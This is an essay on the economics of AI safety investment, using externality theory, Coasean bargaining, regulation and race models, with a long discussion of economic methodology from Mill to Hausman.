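In a related argument, another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reasoned that aeroplanes don't make the world worse, because people fly only if the benefits outweigh the risk. Those who fly are better off on average, even though some of them die. On this view, an unsafe technology can do great harm overall only if its failures mainly hurt people who don't use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. The contributor also expected such harms to shrink over time, because the more dangerous a technology is, the less anyone wants to use it, and everyone has some reason to make it safer.

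In reply, another contributor pointed out that competition can outweigh these incentives. During the Cold War, American planners kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air despite the risk of accidents, because this made the weapons more useful. In 1968 one of the bombers crashed in Greenland, a Danish territory. Denmark had declared itself a nuclear-free zone, but it could not make the United States comply or offer the Americans a safer alternative. The first contributor accepted the example but thought that weapons were a special case, and that accidents with widely used civilian AI systems were less likely to cause a lasting disaster.

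The comparison with aeroplanes is misleading for extinction, even if almost everyone uses AI. People can avoid dying as passengers in a plane crash by refusing to fly, but refusing to buy an AI subscription would not protect them if AI killed everyone. Customers will therefore pay extra for a system that is less likely to harm them personally, but not for one that is less likely to destroy the world. Similarly, in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the price of the system falls if buyers expect it to harm its own users, but the harm that each household suffers from other people's use has no effect on the price.

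Barnett's objection has a similar weakness. The developer in that model suffers the external harm just as each household does, but it counts only its own share. With N households, a planner for the whole society would count N + 1 shares.

Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it without paying for it and without leaving less for others, as with national defence. A lower risk of extinction is also a public good. The developer pays for the safety work, but everyone alive benefits, including its competitors.

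A rough calculation shows how much larger the world's loss could be than the developer's. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and each life is worth $10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks. For example, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million. The deaths of all the staff would then be a loss of $50 billion, while the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, 1.6 million times as much.

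Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. The measure is worth $50,000 to the staff and, if the company is worth $800 billion, another $800,000 to its owners. The total of $850,000 is less than the measure costs, so a developer that counts only losses to its staff and owners turns it down, even though it is worth $80 billion to everyone together.

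The developer can also pay its staff for the risk they run. If a life is valued at $10 million, an extra $100,000 in pay would compensate an employee for a 1% chance of death. The other 8 billion people would run the same risk without any payment.

Barnett is right that self-preservation would stop a developer if the danger were great enough. Suppose a project would earn the company $85 billion and also bring the world $100 trillion in benefits. The company has $850 billion to lose, counting its own value and the lives of its staff, so it goes ahead if it thinks the risk of extinction is below 10%. Humanity as a whole should accept a risk of at most 0.125%. At risks between 0.125% and 10%, a rational and fully informed developer would proceed when it should not.

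These sums depend heavily on the assumption that developers care only about themselves, which Askell and colleagues did not find plausible. Developers have families and friends, and most people care at least a little about strangers. Even a little concern would matter, because there are so many strangers. A developer willing to give up $1,000 to save each stranger's life would count an extra loss of $8 trillion, ten times the value of the company.

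The figure for society is also uncertain. It omits future generations, who matter a great deal on some moral views. It is several hundred times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it. Values derived from small risks are also a poor guide to what people would accept for certain death. They are more reliable for small changes in the chance of extinction, as in the example of the $1 million safety measure. Even if the true figure were a thousand times lower, that measure would be worth $80 million to society, 80 times its cost.

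All this assumes that one developer controls the risk. If several do, the fact that extinction would kill them all can give each a reason to continue. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a critical number of competitors, the companies keep racing even though building it has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. A developer that cared only about its own survival could reason the same way, since leaving the race would not protect it from the companies that remained.

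## When does the same theory predict enough safety, or too much?

The argument so far assumes that nothing offsets the gap between what a developer would lose in a catastrophe and what everyone would lose. In standard economics, several things could offset it. Victims could pay for extra care, customers could pay more for safer products, companies could fear for their reputations, courts and governments could step in, and owners could care about other people. Each can raise safety spending, in some models to the best amount for society or beyond it. It is much less clear that they would work for a catastrophe with billions of victims, some not yet born.

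### Paying the developer to be careful

The British economist Ronald Coase challenged Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his main example, cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, a third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he owes nothing, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so adding the third steer means giving up $3. The herd is the same size in both cases, but the farmer is poorer when the cattle-raiser owes nothing.

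A similar deal looks attractive in the worked example. Another $6 billion of safety spending would reduce expected losses by only $1.9 billion for the developer but by about $36 billion for everyone else. If everyone else paid the developer $5 billion to do the work, both sides would gain.

Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) version, rational people who can make deals at no cost will use resources efficiently, whichever of them starts out with the legal rights. Coase himself called the assumption of costless deals "very unrealistic", because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to be an improvement when smoke affects many people.

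The theorem strictly holds only for two parties, as Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) explain in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*. They cite research on oil companies that drew from the same underground field. Four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups reached no agreement.

An AI catastrophe could have 8 billion victims. If the $16 trillion loss fell evenly on all of them, the extra safety work would be worth about $4.50 to each person and would cost each about 50 cents. But if finding people, explaining the deal and collecting the money cost more than $4 per person, the deal would not be worth making. Each person would also do better to refuse and let the others pay.

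In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) model this temptation. People first decide whether to join the negotiations, and then only those who joined bargain with each other. The model has an efficient outcome, but even very small transaction costs eliminate it. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment in which outcomes also fell short of full efficiency, though by less than Dixit and Olson predicted.

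Governments could negotiate for their citizens, which would cut the number of parties from billions to about 200, still far more than twelve oil companies. A deal among a few governments might help anyway, since Deryugina and colleagues cite a proof that bargains among many parties improve welfare even when they fall short of the best outcome. But people not yet born cannot pay or sign a contract.

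### Bees and orchards

Private deals sometimes solve problems that economists thought they could not. In 1952 the economist James Meade used apple orchards and beehives to illustrate externalities. In his example, apple blossom feeds the bees but the farmer cannot charge the beekeeper for it, so farmers earn less than their work is worth to everyone. According to Michael Munger on Econlib, Meade concluded that the government would have to provide a subsidy or intervene in some other way.

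In *The Fable of the Bees* (1973), Steven Cheung investigated how farmers and beekeepers actually behaved and found that in Washington State they had been making contracts with each other all along. Apple blossom there yields little honey, so farmers paid beekeepers to bring their hives. Florida's orange blossom yields a lot, and until recently beekeepers there paid the growers.

One externality remained. Bees also pollinate the orchard next door, so a farmer could hire too few hives and rely on the neighbours' bees. Cheung found no contracts that dealt with this. Instead, farmers followed what he called the custom of the orchards, under which each kept or hired as many hives per acre as the neighbours did. Anyone who didn't was considered a "bad neighbor" and could expect trouble from the others.

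Cheung's evidence was thin, covering one year and eight beekeepers, and some of his statistical tests used only four of them. Rucker, Thurman and Burgett (2012), in *Honey Bee Pollination Markets and the Internalization of Reciprocal Benefits*, tested his account on 12 crops over 23 years. Farmers whose crops gave the bees little honey paid about $17 more per hive, as his account implies. When a parasitic mite added about $7 to the beekeepers' costs for each job, fees rose by about $6. American farmers were spending around $350 million a year in this market.

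Cheung complained that economists had put forward the idea of market failure "without the support of careful investigation" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Meade's conclusion followed from his premises, but he wrongly assumed that farmers and beekeepers could not charge each other. Checking his algebra would not have exposed this mistake.

Beekeepers and orchard farmers have advantages that the victims of an AI catastrophe would lack. An unpaid beekeeper can take the hives elsewhere, and farmers can count the hives next door. The same people deal with each other every spring, so they can punish cheating the next year. Outsiders have nothing to withhold from an AI developer and cannot easily see how careful it is, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no later chance to punish carelessness.

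### Customers and reputation

Companies have good reason to invest the best amount in safety if customers know how safe a product is and only customers can be hurt. Askell and colleagues take this result from the economics of product safety and explain why AI may not fit it. Few buyers can judge how safe a complex AI system is, just as few passengers can judge the software that flies their plane. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures. Even well-informed customers would have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, and even less to pay for the safety of future generations.

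Reputation depends on repeated dealings, and a company has little use for a good name after a catastrophe that bankrupts it. But reputation could still help indirectly if the work that prevents everyday failures also makes a catastrophe less likely.

In the worked example, a developer that spent nothing on safety would have a 10% chance of losing $800 billion, an expected loss of $80 billion. Suppose it would also lose $80 billion in sales because its products kept misbehaving, and that safety spending reduces both losses at the same rate. Each dollar of safety work would then be worth twice as much to the developer. It would spend $8.8 billion instead of $7.4 billion, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 0.25% to 0.125%.

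If the two kinds of safety work have little in common, the effect disappears. Teaching a chatbot not to insult customers may do nothing to stop someone from using it to design a weapon. How much the two overlap is a technical question about AI systems, and we can't answer it with economics.

### Companies that spend too much on safety

Tsoy models only everyday failures, and in that model competition can lead companies to spend more on safety than is best for them as a group. For example, the companies might be travel agencies whose chatbots all use one supplier's language model and sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These mistakes cost the agency money or damage its reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because the industry as a whole doesn't gain when business moves between agencies,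 the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

If competition is strong enough, they also spend more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade. This happens when γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of companies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. At γ = 0.5 it takes at least eight companies, and at γ = 0.9 at least three. But this sum leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so spending more than the amount that maximises it is not necessarily too much for society.

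The supplier may spend too little on safety in the same market. Better safety training by the supplier helps every agency at once, and in some cases the agencies would together be willing to pay for more of it. But each negotiates its own fee, so they never make that payment. The kind of bargaining that Coase described fails here, among companies that already have contracts with each other.

In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use, so a travel agency could see their cost in its accounts. Tsoy expressly excludes the risk of a catastrophe, which would not appear in anyone's accounts until the catastrophe happened. The result therefore gives no reason to expect companies to spend too much on preventing one, though it is a reason not to assume that competition always reduces safety spending.

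### Courts and governments

Lawsuits are a weak remedy for a catastrophe because, as the previous section showed, a developer cannot pay more than it has. Askell and colleagues add that some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and that courts can do little if the law lags behind the technology. They also note that future generations cannot penalise a company today.

Dividing liability differently between companies would not help much either. In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the travel agencies to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. For a similar reason, Coase's cattle-raiser and farmer reached the same herd size whoever was liable.

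Regulation is more promising, because a government can set a minimum standard without the victims having to negotiate, sue or buy anything. It can also protect people who are not yet born, if today's voters and officials want to. But a national government may also ignore most of the harm. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a catastrophe hurt everyone equally and the American government counted only its own citizens, it would consider about 4% of the loss, close to the developer's 5% in the worked example.

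Politicians may also have little to gain from prevention. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that they can win credit for responding to a crisis but almost none for preventing one, because voters rarely consider what would otherwise have happened. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Jonathan Wiener, argues that societies can learn from experience to protect shared resources such as fisheries, but tend to misjudge and mismanage catastrophes that almost never happen.

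Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that companies may move abroad to escape national rules. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard below what companies already do changes nothing, while a very strict one can drive the supplier out of the market. The theory is therefore compatible with too little safety, enough or too much, depending on the regulator.

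### Owners who care about strangers

Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as the worst case because they expect other motives to favour safety far more often than they oppose it. Suppose the owners in the worked example care about each dollar that outsiders lose as if it were five cents of their own. They then act as if a catastrophe would cost them $1.56 trillion, so they spend $8.7 billion on safety instead of $7.4 billion, and the risk falls from 0.25% to 0.13%.

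The owners would spend society's best amount, $13.4 billion, only if they valued a stranger's dollar as highly as their own. Owners who also cared about future generations might spend more. Whether that would be too much depends on whether the loss to society includes people not yet born.

Unlike bargaining or lawsuits, this route needs nothing from the victims, so it could protect even people in the distant future. But good intentions might make owners careful about how they build a system without stopping them from building it. Askell and colleagues point out that a company might release a system it considers worse than nothing if it expected a rival to release something worse still.

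### How safe, and how much

Coase's cattle-raiser decides how many steers to keep, which is the activity level, and whether to fence them in, which is the care level. A fence costs $9 a year, so it is worth buying once there are four steers, which would destroy $10 of crops. The six-step argument about AI is only about care. It doesn't follow that developers build too much AI, because AI also benefits people who pay the developer nothing. If a laboratory uses AI to discover a treatment, for example, patients and other researchers may gain far more than the developer earns.

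In the worked example, a developer that chooses its own safety spending has costs of $9.4 billion, including its expected loss from a catastrophe. The best level of care would reduce the cost to everyone from $47.4 billion to $15.4 billion. The table compares three possible systems.

| Value to developer | Value to others | Developer's decision | Net result for everyone | Net result if built with the best care |
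|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $100 billion | Doesn't build | $0 | $89.6 billion gain |
| $12 billion | $100 billion | Builds | $64.6 billion gain | $96.6 billion gain |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Builds | $17.4 billion loss | $14.6 billion gain |

The developer takes too little care with both systems it builds. One of them would leave society worse off unless the developer took more care. The developer also fails to build a third system that would benefit society. So too little safety per system can occur alongside either too much AI or too little.

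Now suppose a government makes the developer pay for all the harm it causes. The developer's costs rise to $15.4 billion. It still builds the $20 billion system, this time with the best care, which turns a loss of $17.4 billion for society into a gain of $14.6 billion. But it abandons the $12 billion system, so society misses out on a gain of $64.6 billion. The policy has corrected one externality, the harm to outsiders, but not the other, the unpaid benefits. A subsidy of $3.4 billion or more for those benefits would make the $12 billion system worth building again.

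This is an instance of the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. They showed that if a market cannot meet one of the many conditions for an ideal market, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Fixing one fault in a market can therefore make people worse off, and finding out whether it does requires knowledge of the other faults.

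Tsoy's appendix contains two similar results, again for everyday accidents. Making the supplier liable for accidents gives it a reason to invest in safety but also makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment. If no amount of training can prevent most of the accident costs, the second effect is stronger and safety spending falls. Counting the harm to consumers can also lower the best amount of safety spending. Safer models are cheaper to use, so companies sell more, which leads to more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

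For the largest catastrophes, it is less doubtful that developers build too much AI. Human extinction would be a loss of about $80 quadrillion on the rough figures in the previous section, so a 0.25% chance of it is an expected loss of $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Few systems could bring benefits on that scale, although one that lowered other risks of extinction might.

### Choosing between the models

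Ordinary microeconomics can predict that a developer spends too little on safety, the right amount or too much, depending on the premises. Someone who holds the theory reading can still derive underinvestment without mentioning rivers or banks, but has to explain why the model with no bargaining, no regulator and no concern for strangers is the right one for AI. Meade, for example, chose a model for orchards without looking at any, and it was wrong.

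Some of the facts needed for this choice are obvious without studying the history of the chemical industry or other past markets. Eight billion people can't negotiate a contract, unborn people buy nothing, and a company can't pay out more than it has. These facts are enough to rule out bargaining, customers and lawsuits as full solutions for the largest catastrophes, so the theory reading passes this part of the test.

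The theory is less useful for predicting regulation and owners' concern for others. The size of a catastrophe does not determine how strictly governments will regulate or how much founders care about strangers, so we have to observe governments and founders to find out. We need evidence from AI research to know whether everyday safety work also prevents catastrophes.

In a talk called *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asked why companies in other private markets don't cut corners on safety more often, if competition pushes them to. In their paper, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield favour the explanation they give for drug companies, which is that outside restraints already hold these companies back. They find these restraints weaker in AI, so if the explanation is right, AI developers are at greater risk of cutting corners.

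But a footnote in the paper allows that some unidentified factor may make it unattractive to compete by cutting safety, and that this factor may apply equally to AI. The good record of drug companies is a reason to doubt the prediction about AI if this second explanation is right, but not if the first is. Both explanations are consistent with the theory, so choosing between them would require comparing industries with strong restraints to industries with weak ones.

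## Do economists trust the theory for its premises or its record?

Askell and colleagues offered two explanations for the good safety record of drug companies, and both assume that the companies respond to the costs they bear. The externality argument makes the same assumption about AI developers, and it is one of the four premises that algebra cannot settle. Few economists doubt it as a rough description of firms, but for almost two centuries they have given different reasons for believing it. Someone who believes it because it fits what we know about people can set aside the histories of pollution, finance and bounded liability and still have most of their reason for believing it, while someone who believes it only because it has predicted well may have no reason left.

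### Mill and the kings who never existed

John Stuart Mill discussed the question in his 1836 essay *On the Definition of Political Economy*, which opens Hausman's anthology *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007). He asked how we could find out whether absolute kings are likely to help or oppress their subjects. Mill's "practical men" would look up what particular despots had done. Theorists would draw on a wider experience of human beings, including what they notice in their own minds, and infer that anyone with a despot's power will misuse it. Mill wrote that this conclusion would "lose nothing of its certainty even if absolute kings had never ...".

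Mill's method is close to the theory reading of the externality argument, since no AI catastrophe has happened yet. A follower of Mill can expect a developer that bears 5% of a loss to give the other 95% little weight, without knowing that chemical companies poisoned rivers. Mill called his method "a priori", meaning only that it needs no experience of the specific case, but he thought its premises still come from watching people.

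Mill also doubted that specific experience could settle much by itself. To learn how trade restrictions affect a nation's wealth, he wrote, we would need two nations alike in every other respect, and we will never find them. Anyone who compares the chemical industry with banking to learn how liability affects safety faces the same problem.

Economists of Mill's time reasoned about an imaginary person who always seeks the most wealth for the least labour. Mill compared this person to the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth. Real people have other motives, which he called disturbing causes and compared to friction. These motives do not cancel the desire for wealth, just as gravity still pulls on a rising balloon while the air pushes it up harder.

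So for Mill, the premise that firms respond to the costs they bear describes a tendency. It would support the claim that AI developers tend to spend too little on safety. To claim that they actually do, he would have to account for other forces, such as regulation or owners' concern for outsiders. In the worked example, owners who cared a little about outsiders spent more on safety, but still much less than was best for society.

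Mill warned that someone who overlooks a single cause may reason correctly from all the others and end up further from the truth. He therefore called comparison with actual events an "indispensable supplement" to the theory. He thought an economist who skips it is like a geographer who can tell a sailor where every port is but not where his own ship is.

### Did Mill come to demand more?

Mill returned to the subject in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he divided the deductive method into three steps. Scientists who study the tides, for example, first learn the laws of gravity and motion from other evidence, then deduce how the sea should move, and then compare their prediction with the actual tides. In this book Mill wrote that confidence in such a science comes from "the accordance between its results and those of observation" rather than from the reasoning.

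Hausman (1981), in *John Stuart Mill's Philosophy of Economics*, took this to mean that Mill had changed his mind. On his reading, Mill was content in 1836 with truths about an imaginary case, but in 1843 he would not call a rough generalisation about the economy a law unless observation confirmed it.

The historian of economics Neil de Marchi (1986), in *Mill's Unrevised Philosophy of Economics*, disagreed. He pointed out that the *Logic* repeats long passages of the 1836 essay, and that Mill republished the essay almost unchanged in 1844, a year after he had supposedly abandoned one of its main ideas. De Marchi thought Mill had always treated checking as part of applying economics. On this reading, a failed prediction shows how far the abstract truth is from the actual case, but the abstract truth is still a law. De Marchi accepted that Hausman's account fits modern economics better than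 Mill's own.

The dates support de Marchi's reading of Mill. The dispute matters to the AI argument in one kind of case. Suppose researchers studied fifty industries in which outsiders bore the harm and found that the firms took as much care as firms anywhere else. On de Marchi's reading, Mill would keep the premise and look for the force that had outweighed it, while on Hausman's he would have to ask whether the premise was a law at all. On either reading, someone who wants to know what AI developers will do should check the theory before relying on it.

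Predictions about catastrophes are hard to check. The *Logic*, in a passage de Marchi quotes, discusses cases where social scientists can neither experiment nor observe many instances. In such cases only the predicted event can really test the prediction, so the test "comes too late to be of any avail for practical guidance". After human extinction, nobody could make the test at all. But the externality argument is a prediction about safety spending, and outsiders can observe at least some of that spending before anything goes wrong.

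### Facts of ordinary life

Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, put more weight on the premises and less on the checking. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he gave a few main postulates: people can rank the things they want, production takes more than one kind of input, and nobody is certain what will be scarce in future. He thought we need no experiments to establish these because they are "so much the stuff of our everyday experience" that they are obvious once stated.

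None of these postulates is about profits or catastrophes. To reach the premise about firms, we also need the familiar fact that people take more notice of a cost when they pay it themselves. When ten people split a restaurant bill equally, a $50 lobster costs the person who orders it $5, so some people order it who would not if they were eating alone. A developer that bears 5% of a loss is similarly tempted to spend less on safety.

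On Robbins's view, much of the argument holds even without evidence from cases like river pollution and banking. But the everyday experience behind it concerns individual people and modest, frequent costs. An AI company is a large organisation whose managers may not lose what its shareholders lose, and the cost it faces is a small chance of losing everything.

Experiments suggest that people handle risky losses less consistently than the model assumes. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. About three-quarters preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths, about three-quarters of another group preferred the gamble.

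A manager who sees $7.4 billion of safety work as a certain loss and a catastrophe as only a possibility might also take the gamble and spend less than the model predicts. But many people buy insurance and lottery tickets, which suggests they sometimes give small chances too much weight. We know from ordinary life that costs matter to people, but not how much a 0.25% chance of ruin matters to a board of directors.

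### A premise that cannot fail

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed more certainty than this. In *Human Action* (1949), he argued that the basic propositions of economics are a priori, like those of logic and mathematics, so no experience could confirm or refute them. He derived them from the idea of action. To act is to use some means to get something one prefers, and whatever one gives up to get it is the cost.

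If Mises is right, we can know that firms respond to costs without observing any firm, and this premise would hold however much AI differs from earlier technologies. But it would hold equally for a developer that spent nothing on safety, one that spent $7.4 billion and one that spent all its money, since each chose what it preferred.

Mises believed that firms miscalculate when part of the cost of their activity falls on others, and he blamed gaps in liability law. But this conclusion depends on owners valuing their own money more than the safety of strangers. Mises left questions about what particular people want to historical understanding, not to a priori theory.

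People who have never read Mises can make this mistake too. Suppose a government levies the corrective tax described earlier, and extra safety work would save a developer far more in tax than it would cost, but the developer changes nothing. A defender of the premise can reply that the company must value speed or independence more than money. If the developer had spent more on safety, the same defender would have said that it valued money. When we infer a firm's aims from whatever it does, the premise fits every outcome and so predicts none.

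To avoid the trap, we have to decide what the firm wants before we look at what it does. We could use executives' bonus terms, for example, or the company's contracts with its investors. The premise can then turn out to be false, so we learn something if it holds.

In the 1930s, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a less demanding theory, which left people's aims unspecified but required their choices to be consistent. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another is affordable should not later buy the second when the first is affordable. Likewise, a developer that skips a long safety test in January should not run the same test in June if it could afford both options each time and nothing else had changed. We can test even this rule only if we assume that the developer's aims stayed the same.

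Mill's tendencies can have the same problem, because a determined theorist can blame every failure on some disturbing cause. In 1938 the economist Terence Hutchison complained that it is easy to assert a tendency if it never has to prevail. One could say that human beings tend towards immortality but that something always gets in the way.

Hausman answers that an excuse must have implications of its own that we can test in other cases. If regulators keep drug companies from cutting corners on safety, companies in countries with weak regulators should cut corners more often, and the excuse fails if they don't.

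### Only predictions count

In the 1940s Richard Lester surveyed businesses about how they made decisions, and their answers did not match the textbook theory of the firm. Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist (not the Friedman who proposed shared residual liability), replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the mismatch did not matter.

Friedman gave the example of a tree whose leaves grow as if each one were seeking the most sunlight. This hypothesis predicts where the leaves will be thickest, although leaves don't seek anything. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations for the balls' motion. Friedman judged a theory by whether it predicts the events it is meant to explain, and he trusted the hypothesis that firms maximise their returns because of "the repeated failure of its implications to be contradicted".

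On this view, support for the theory has to come from successful predictions about how firms treat harm to outsiders, which make up the market record, so asking the staff of AI companies whether they care about safety is as pointless as Lester's survey. The plausibility of the premise doesn't help either. Without the market record, the argument about AI is an untested hypothesis.

A defender could point out that the theory also predicts how firms respond to wages and fuel prices, and that we can keep this evidence even if we ignore pollution and banking. The argument then keeps much of its support if the theory is meant to explain every response of a firm to a cost, but this evidence doesn't count if the theory is meant to explain only the care firms take to prevent rare disasters that hurt strangers. Friedman's essay does not specify how broadly to define what the theory explains in a case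 like this.

Hausman's *Why Look Under the Hood?* criticises Friedman by comparing a theory to a used car. The buyer wants to know only how well the car will run, but a sensible buyer still asks a mechanic to inspect the engine, because a test drive covers only a few of the miles the buyer cares about. The inspection is most useful when the car is about to go somewhere new.

Even someone who cares only about prediction has reason to examine the theory's premises, and more reason the less the new case resembles the old ones. Someone who thinks AI is too unlike past industries to learn from them should therefore look more closely at how developers make decisions, including what their staff say about it.

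### Why economists rarely blame the premise

Hausman, in the second edition of *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (2023), argues that in practice economists behave more like Mill than like Friedman, whatever they say about method. Confidence in the implications of economics, he writes, "derives mainly from confidence in its axioms". When a prediction fails, economists change the model but seldom the axioms. In 1981 Hausman had thought Mill's deductive method had only a little to contribute to understanding modern economics, but the book defends a version of it.

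When a prediction about a real market fails, economists have good reason to blame whichever assumption they trusted least, because no such prediction follows from one premise alone. Each prediction also depends on simplifying assumptions, for example that buyers are well informed or that nothing else changed that year.

Suppose an economist is 95% sure of the premise that firms respond to costs and 50% sure of the simplifications, and then learns that they cannot both be true. If the two were initially independent, her confidence in the premise falls only to about 90%, while her confidence in the simplifications falls to about 5%. If she had been 95% sure of the simplifications too, as she might be in a careful experiment, her confidence in each would fall to about 49%.

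Minimum wages are a well-known example. If firms respond to the costs they bear, a higher minimum wage should lead them to hire fewer unskilled workers. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania and found no fall in employment. Other economists disputed the result. Those who accepted it mostly concluded that employers had some power to set wages or that restaurants had raised their prices, and hardly anyone gave up the premise that firms respond to their costs.

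A clean experiment can do more to weaken a theory. In the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people would choose a likely small prize over a long shot at a large one, but demand a higher price to sell the long shot. This contradicts the textbook idea that people have a stable ranking of what they want. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment, expecting to discredit it, and got the same result. Other economists spent years trying to explain the result away before they began to study its causes.

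Hausman thinks the axiom that firms maximise profits is a worse approximation than the axiom that extra inputs bring diminishing returns, because firms pursue many aims besides profit. Economists keep the profit assumption partly because it is roughly right and partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. Manageable mathematics is a good reason to use the assumption in a model, but it is not evidence about how Anthropic or OpenAI behaves.

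If Hausman is right about where economists' confidence comes from, the externality argument loses little when we discard the precedents, because economists never relied on them heavily. The argument would still rest on experience of how people and firms behave. But for the same reason, new evidence would also do little to change their confidence in the premise. If one AI developer spent far more on safety than the theory predicts, an economist could reasonably blame the estimate of its potential losses or the assumed effectiveness of safety work. A believer in the premise would learn little from the case, and so would a sceptic if the prediction came true.

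### How little psychology the premise needs

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, asked in 1962 whether some predictions about markets need any assumption about rational behaviour. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) describes his argument that when the price of a good rises, people can no longer afford some of the purchases they could make before, so buyers as a group will buy less of that good even if they choose foolishly.

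Suppose a thousand households each have $100 to spend on bread and milk, and each divides the money at random. If a loaf costs $1, they buy 50 loaves each on average. If the price doubles, no household can buy more than 50, and the average falls to 25, even though nobody has compared options or tried to save money. Becker applied similar reasoning to firms, which cannot make losses forever.

By the same reasoning, a tax on AI risk could work even if nobody at the company paying it understood why. Suppose a developer with $40 billion picks its safety budget at random, anywhere from nothing to the full amount. In the worked example, its average budget is $20 billion and the average chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%. If the government demands the corrective tax in advance, the developer can't afford a safety budget below about $7.7 billion, because the budget and the tax together would cost more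 than $40 billion. If it chooses at random from the budgets it can still afford, the average budget rises to about $24 billion and the average risk falls to about 0.013%.

But this derivation supports only half of the externality argument. It implies that taxing developers for the risk would make them more careful, but it doesn't show that they are too careless now. Without the tax, the random developer spends $20 billion on average, more than the $13.4 billion that is best for society. To conclude that developers spend too little, we have to add that they look for ways to save money, or that competition removes the ones that don't.

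An explanation based on competition would need few assumptions about psychology, but competition would probably push safety spending below even the $7.4 billion that a rational, self-interested developer would choose. Of 100 developers that spent nothing on safety, about 90 would escape a catastrophe, and each would have $7.4 billion more than a rival with the same income that had spent that amount. For a long time, the careless companies would look well run. This pressure is weaker while investors are willing to cover losses, as they have been for many AI start-ups.

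The Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really removed rationality from the theory. Becker's consumers respond to given prices, but somebody has to set those prices and notice when they are wrong. A baker with unsold loaves has a reason to cut the price. No market sets a price on the risk of an AI catastrophe in this way, so a government or an insurer would have to estimate the risk, charge the developer for it and care whether the developer paid.

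## Is an economic model itself an analogy?

On the theory reading, the argument about AI developers involves no comparison with chemical companies or banks. But an economist who uses a model may still be comparing real companies with an imaginary one. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, suggest that economists often treat a model as one more case to compare with the problem in front of them, as they would a past event or an experiment. If the safety model works this way, any conclusion about AI developers drawn from it relies on an analogy.

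### Rules and cases

An estate agent who prices every flat in a district at $5,000 per square metre is using a rule. An agent who looks up what three similar flats sold for and adjusts for the differences is reasoning from cases. A rule is short and makes people feel they understand the market, but its user has to state where it applies, and a counterexample counts against it. Someone reasoning from cases doesn't have to state such a boundary, but does have to judge which cases are similar.

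Gilboa and colleagues use this distinction to explain why economists keep proving theorems from assumptions they know are false. Tversky used to say that if someone gave him an axiom about individual behaviour, he would design the experiment that refuted it. Such refutations would be devastating if economists were stating rules, but they matter less if economists are collecting cases.

Their main example is George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer, but only the owner knows how good it is. At a price of $8,000, owners offer only cars they value at less than that. The average car on sale is then worth $4,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $8,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, although every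 car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Gilboa and colleagues compare Akerlof's proof to a report that buyers and sellers of a certain kind once existed and no car changed hands, although Akerlof had not observed any market. An economist who wants to use the proof to learn about health insurance has to judge how closely insurers and patients resemble those buyers and sellers.

On this view, a model whose mathematics is correct can fail only by being unlike the problem. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the other player takes it. In experiments, people behave differently. These results refute the theory if it is a rule, but if it is a case, an economist can keep both the theory and the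 experiments and ask which one a real negotiation resembles more, given the people, sums and time involved.

The mathematics of the safety model can be read as a general rule or as a single case. If it is a rule, it implies that developers who bear only part of a loss take more risk than society would, and a real developer that bore 5% of the loss and still took less risk than society wanted would refute it. If it describes one imaginary developer, such a company would only show that some real developers differ from the imaginary one.

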